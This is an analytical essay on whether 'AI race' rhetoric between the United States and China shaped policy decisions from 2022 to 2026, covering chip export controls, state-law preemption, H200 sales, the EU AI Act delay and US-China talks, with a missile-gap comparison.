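*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) makes the best-known case against race language. It separates three dangers because each can arise without the next.

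Race rhetoric can do harm even if nobody races. It suggests that one side's gain is the other's loss, and makes it harder to have a slow, open discussion of what AI is for. CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, argues that it also makes sharing information about risks politically sensitive. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) criticizes the focus on two countries and calls for more attention to others, including those in the Global South.

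The rhetoric can also start a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety and the risk of armed conflict rises. This requires one country to treat the other's words or plans as a reason to speed up. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* gives examples from 140 Chinese articles. In one, Wang Li, of a state-owned defense electronics company, describes American research plans as an attempt to widen the gap with potential opponents and concludes that "China urgently needs to catch up". Wang was responding to American plans, not just American language, so softer language might not have helped.

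Finally, even if the winner's AI works safely, a decisive lead could concentrate enormous power in one government or company. People who want the United States to win generally see such a lead as the purpose of the race. They disagree with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh about whether any single country can be trusted with it, and softer language wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The experiments mostly address the harm from rhetoric alone. The Chinese data-sharing study supports the concern, while the null results from the United States suggest that a single short message does little. Years of repetition could have a much larger effect than one paragraph in a survey, but that effect is much harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign people to years of exposure.

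### The case for calling it a race

Defenders of race language can reply that it describes a real rivalry. If two governments are competing for military and economic advantage, avoiding the word could leave the public unprepared. Race language may also help win funding for useful things. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters had wanted federal money for education for years, and the Soviet threat helped them get it.

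*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) accepts that an us-versus-them message wins government support, but argues that it also encourages China to join a risky race. If both are true, the net benefit depends on what the government buys. Better security at AI labs, for example, makes theft harder and should threaten China much less than new weapons would.

People can take the rivalry seriously and still support diplomacy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects little progress from talks with China on catastrophic risks. It still recommends more diplomacy on military AI and AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety. But it wants the United States to promote an optimistic vision of AI abroad and focus less on risks, which is close to what critics of race language fear.

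Little evidence supports the hope that a common rival will unite a divided country. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* tested this with messages about the threat from China and found no statistically significant fall in any of its four measures of hostility between Republicans and Democrats. The messages were not specifically about AI, and they might still have increased support for spending.

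### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how race language and bad information can reinforce each other. In an August 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. They were estimating what Soviet factories could build, not counting missiles.

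Several people had reasons to promote the idea of a missile gap. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop published even more alarming numbers, and Democratic senators, including Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. The Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the secret flights. The planes had also photographed too little of the Soviet Union to settle the matter.

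Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. In February 1961 his new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House contradicted him. In March, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build land-based missiles faster. By September, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four intercontinental missiles. The forecast for 1961 had been 500, more than a hundred times the true number.

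The correction didn't stop the American buildup, which continued until 1967. By the time of the correction, the armed forces, Congress and manufacturers had plans and budgets that no longer depended on the original estimate. Some of the spending was useful, because missiles on submarines are hard to destroy in a surprise attack and so reduce the pressure to fire first. But many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead.

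The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The central claim about missiles was false, while Chinese AI models are close behind American ones. Evaluators can download and test many of those models, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile. Missiles also have almost no civilian use, whereas much of the money for AI comes from companies that expect to sell it, so AI spending would continue without talk of a race. A government that overestimated the Soviet Union mainly bought too many missiles, while one that overestimates China might approve AI systems that their own developers can't control.

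The missile gap is a closer parallel for things outsiders can't inspect, such as unreleased models and the total number of chips in China. Estimates of China's compute already differ several-fold, and officials with better figures may be unable to publish them, as Eisenhower was.

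## Race arguments in regulation, chip exports and diplomacy

The American missile buildup continued after officials learned that the Soviet Union was far behind, so the missile gap can't have been the only reason for it. Similarly, the race with China may not fully explain American AI policy. Officials cite the race to justify decisions that contradict one another, and they would probably have made some of those decisions anyway.

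### A test for influence

To judge whether race framing shaped a decision, it helps to ask:

- Who used the race argument, and did they use it before the decision or only when announcing it?
- Which indicator of the rival's position did they cite, if any?
- What did the government do differently afterwards?
- Would lobbying, economic interests or party politics explain the decision equally well?

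Suppose a senator who has opposed business regulation for 20 years votes against an AI safety bill and mentions China. The senator would probably have voted the same way anyway, so the speech is weak evidence that the race argument affected the vote. If a supporter of the bill switches sides after a briefing that the American lead has shrunk from a year to three months, the argument probably made the difference. A decision that costs a government's powerful supporters money is also better evidence of the argument's influence than one they asked for.

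### The 2025 action plan

The Trump administration released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It lists more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and promote American AI abroad. The plan opens by arguing, as quoted in Asia Times, that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and that America must win as it won the space race. The argument includes no measure of that ecosystem or of how close China is.

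Trump's push to deregulate AI began before the plan. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's main AI order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The platform's sentence about the order didn't mention China. Carvao (2025), in *What Trump's AI Action Plan Means*, notes that the plan also followed months of industry dealmaking. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with lawmakers, hosted the launch event with the podcast All-In, whose presenters included David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI.

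Party politics and industry support therefore explain the deregulation at least as well as the race argument does. They don't explain the plan's call for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including checks on where chips end up, which chip companies had little reason to want. The race argument probably mattered more there.

### Overriding state AI laws

Without a broad federal AI law, American states have passed their own, and the administration has repeatedly tried to override them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes two early attempts that failed in Congress. The first was a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025. The second was a later effort to attach a ban to the annual defense bill.

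In November 2025, before trying again to override state AI laws, Trump warned that China could "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced 50 state ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). The following month he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

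Trump cited no indicator in the order, and arithmetic suggests that state laws are a small threat to the American lead in models. If the laws slowed American labs by 2%, the labs would lose about a week of progress a year. Losing a seven-month lead in three years would take a slowdown of about 19% (7 months out of 36), assuming that Chinese labs advanced at the pace American labs would otherwise have kept. Supporters of a single standard have a stronger argument about start-ups, which can't easily afford lawyers for 50 sets of rules. But that argument is about business costs and doesn't depend on competition with China.

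The order's exemptions are also hard to reconcile with the goal of winning a race. Trump asked for draft legislation that would leave alone state laws on child safety and most state laws on data centers. Compute is one of America's biggest advantages over China, so a government focused on winning would probably have started with the laws that slow data centers down. Exempting most of those laws makes more sense as a way to avoid a fight with voters who dislike having data centers nearby.

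Lobbying is also a strong rival explanation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that big technology firms were increasingly pressing Congress for federal standards that would override state laws. Technology companies had sought the same in privacy law for years, without needing a race with China as the reason.

In March 2026 the White House and House Republicans tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more serious compromise, a 269-page draft bill. It would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years, but let them keep regulating how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in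 annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Labor unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours.

### Guardrails after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a major factor in their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to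 the changes by December 1.

Even lawmakers who want stricter AI rules now talk about US leadership. A new bipartisan caucus in the House aims to curb AI's dangers while keeping the American lead.

Trump's position shifted in November, though the race argument stayed the same. On November 8 he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19, in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Bloomberg quoted him as saying "robust regulation" instead of "globalist regulation", which would also cover domestic rules. The next day he announced that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping would set up "joint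 guardrails".

He also changed his description of China's position. In November 2025 he argued against state rules by warning that China could easily catch up. A year later, in the CBS interview, he put China "one year behind us", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), but still used the race as a reason to keep rules light. This suggests that the size of the lead isn't driving the policy. The election and the outages better explain his softer tone. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the outages led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

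### Chip controls to preserve a lead

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips there (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2023). The agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the controls covered chips "critical for military advantage".

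Three weeks before the decision, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the race argument in a speech. He said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This was a change of policy. A country that aims to stay two generations ahead can keep selling older chips as newer ones arrive, but seeking the largest possible lead gives it a reason to stop its rival from advancing at all.

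The race frame plausibly made the controls much broader than they would otherwise have been. Lobbying can't explain the controls, because the industry stood to lose from them. Nvidia had already warned investors that new licensing requirements put about $400 million of sales in a single quarter at risk. Ordinary military caution is a better alternative explanation, since governments have kept weapons technology from their enemies for centuries without talking about a race. But such caution usually means refusing military buyers, and these controls applied to the whole country.

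Later rules mostly closed gaps in the earlier ones. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the 2022 limits, and in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover them and extended the licensing requirements to more countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

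In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the spread of advanced chips worldwide. Countries and companies that accepted security conditions could still get large numbers of them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), but did not formally do so for another 18 months.

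### Chip sales to keep rivals dependent

Race arguments are also used to support selling chips to China. The argument is that if Chinese companies build their AI on American chips and software, Huawei loses customers, American companies gain revenue for research, and Washington can still threaten to cut off supply. In July 2025, the administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio praised the action plan for ensuring that the world "continues to run on American technology" (White House (2025)).

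In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak speed. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. Before it, BIS presumed that it would refuse such sales. Afterwards it judged each application separately, provided that:

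- the chips were already on sale in the United States and the exports would not delay any American order;
- total shipments of a chip to China came to no more than half of its shipments to American customers;
- an independent American laboratory had tested the chips;
- the buyer screened its own customers.

BIS called the change necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It didn't explain how selling better chips to China would protect that leadership, or say how large the lead was. The conditions give American buyers priority, but a ban would have protected them at least as well.

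An example with invented numbers can test the case for selling chips to China. Suppose Chinese companies make 20 units of compute this year, and their output would grow by 50% a year without foreign competition. Suppose the United States could sell China 30 units a year, and that losing customers to American sellers would slow the growth of Chinese output to 30% a year.

| Year | New compute without US sales | New compute with US sales | Total so far without | Total so far with |
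|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 45 | 64 | 95 | 170 |
| 5 | 101 | 87 | 264 | 331 |
| 7 | 228 | 127 | 643 | 562 |

Chip sales give China more compute for the first six years and less after that. Someone who thinks the next three years will decide the competition should oppose them, while someone who expects it to last decades could support them. The argument for sales also depends on their slowing Huawei down. If Beijing guarantees Huawei's orders whatever Nvidia offers, China gets the extra chips and its own industry grows just as fast.

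Beijing does seem to be doing something like that. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. If they were all H200s, they would have added about a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. But none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a shortage of Chinese orders, as China tried to build its own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). So far the policy has not made China dependent or given it much compute.

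Lobbying explains the H200 decision well. The decision followed months of effort by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. Trade diplomacy matters too. In September 2025 BIS extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on the list. Six weeks later it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025), which shows that the administration did not put its lead in technology above everything else.

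### The November 2026 rule and its causes

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them. In mid-November 2026, BIS moved to restrict this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips are going to any data center outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. Voice of America's Ukrainian service puts that amount at roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Data centers that only run recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, unless the buyer is American.

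John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, supported the rule by arguing that it would protect American leadership in the race for superintelligence. The House had already passed a bill on remote access in January, and Bessent had spent months pushing for action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Advisers who didn't want to upset relations with Beijing slowed him down.

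American authorities have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, helped divert chips to China.

The timing supports Doshi, and so does the Bureau of Industry and Security's unusual announcement of the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, rather than the department that issued it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions predictions of intense oversight by the new Congress. The race argument gave officials a reason for the rule, but the scandal probably determined when they acted and which side of the administration won.

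Both sides were still describing AI as a race in December. Huang told senators that America must win the global AI competition and that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The same week, Moolenaar said Nvidia had "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one proposal that Lau and colleagues describe, would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them.

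### What the controls did

The controls shifted demand to other countries as well as reducing it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips as demand in China collapsed, because new data centers in those countries rented computing power to Chinese companies. Most people in the industry thought these rentals were legal. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for new powers to regulate it. But BIS now says that its 2023 rules already covered chips bought to serve a Chinese customer.

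It is harder to tell how the controls affected Chinese AI. They made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, and executives at Chinese labs complain about this. But the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of about seven months since 2023, and the gap is about the same now, so the controls haven't clearly widened it. They may have kept it from closing, which many supporters would say was the goal, but nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have done with unlimited chips. The controls also had loopholes, so the past four years don't show what tighter controls would have done.

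The controls gave China a stronger reason to replace American chips, although its big chip programs are older than the controls.

### Research funding and immigration

The race argument alone does not determine US policy. If it did, the United States would be spending more on research and admitting more scientists. In 2021 a congressional commission on AI warned that China could take the lead, and recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and making it easier for skilled foreigners to stay.

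Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, with about $52 billion for the chip industry. Its supporters often cited China, but a chip shortage and the prospect of factory jobs also helped it pass. Much of the research money that the act authorized never arrived. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university AI research, by more than half. It also imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. Opponents could argue that both measures would hurt the United States in the AI race, but the administration's views on universities and immigration outweighed that argument.

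### Competitiveness in Europe

European officials talk more about not falling further behind than about winning. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. He cited the US share of foundational AI models since 2017, about 70%, and criticized the burden of EU technology rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included changes to the EU's AI Act.

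The AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems built into products such as machinery by a year, to August 2028.

The argument came first, an indicator supported it, and the policy changed, so this case meets the test better than the American campaign against state laws does. But the delay also has a good practical explanation, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and several countries had not appointed regulators. Large European companies had also lobbied for a pause. Late standards alone might have caused a delay, but the worry about competitiveness probably made it longer and easier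 to pass. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so the EU was adding rules as well as removing them.

### China's policies in their own terms

The State Council's 2017 plan passes parts of the test too, since the council made a competitive argument and cited indicators. But the council also had domestic economic reasons, and China had been making industrial plans with targets for decades. International competition probably did more to raise the plan's ambition, especially its goal of leading the world by 2030, than to create the policy.

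The AI+ guidelines that China's State Council issued in August 2025 are mostly about using AI within China. They group tasks into science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with the aim of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. A country could reach that goal without having the best models. Similarly, Chinese officials said in the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that they want specialized AI in every industry, not an all-powerful superintelligence. They have an interest in saying this because they are also asking for fewer chip controls, but the domestic guidelines are consistent with the claim.

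China's competition with the United States is clearest in chips. In April 2025 Xi called for self-reliance in AI, including its hardware, and the small number of H200 orders suggests that Chinese companies acted on this. American export controls are a direct cause of that policy, so the American race argument may have influenced China's chip policy more than any Chinese race argument did.

### Talks between rivals

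The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI, while the Chinese wanted an end to the chip restrictions, and that no other meeting followed. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 2025 the United States and China dealt with each other on AI mainly over chips and trade. Three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, but the United States did not take up the idea.

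Talks resumed at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors, such as terrorists. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side has published details of the "joint guardrails".

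Rivalry can block such agreements. Each side fears that the other will use talks to slow it down, and China sees chip controls as proof. The new rule on remote access took effect on the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. The Geneva talks stalled over chip controls, which is good evidence that rivalry can block agreements.

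Rivalry can also motivate agreement, because two powerful rivals have the most to lose from a misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Bessent gives a different argument, that the United States can "afford" to negotiate because it is winning. If he means it, American support for the talks depends on the country's measured lead, and a strong Chinese model could end that support. That would be a poor reason to stop, since an emergency channel is most useful when the two sides are closely matched and nervous.

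So far the two governments have agreed only on measures that don't slow either side's AI development. Requiring human approval for military operations doesn't limit how capable the AI can be, and a hotline doesn't delay a training run. They have agreed to no limits on training or releasing models, and American officials say chip controls aren't up for negotiation. Rivalry hasn't prevented agreement, but it seems to have kept the hardest subjects out of it. The talks probably happened because both governments fear shared dangers, such as AI agents that break into computer systems.

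### Which decisions the frame changed

| Decision | Best rival explanation | Likely role of the race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of October 2022 | Ordinary military caution | Made them much broader |
| Deregulation in the 2025 action plan | Party commitments, industry support | Justified it |
| Attempts to override state laws | Lobbying for a single standard | Justified them |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Trade deal | None visible |
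| H200 sales | Nvidia's lobbying, relations with China | Mostly justified them |
| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | The Nvidia scandal | Gave the reason but not the timing |
| Delay in the EU's AI Act | Late technical standards | Probably made it longer |
| US-China agreements of 2026 | Shared fear of accidents and misuse | Kept limits on AI development out |

The race argument is most likely to have changed a decision in the case of the 2022 chip controls, which went against business interests. Where companies already wanted the result, as with state AI laws and H200 exports, it mostly gave officials a respectable way to explain their decisions. The argument also failed at times. Only one senator voted to keep the ban on state AI laws, and the administration was not persuaded to welcome more foreign engineers.
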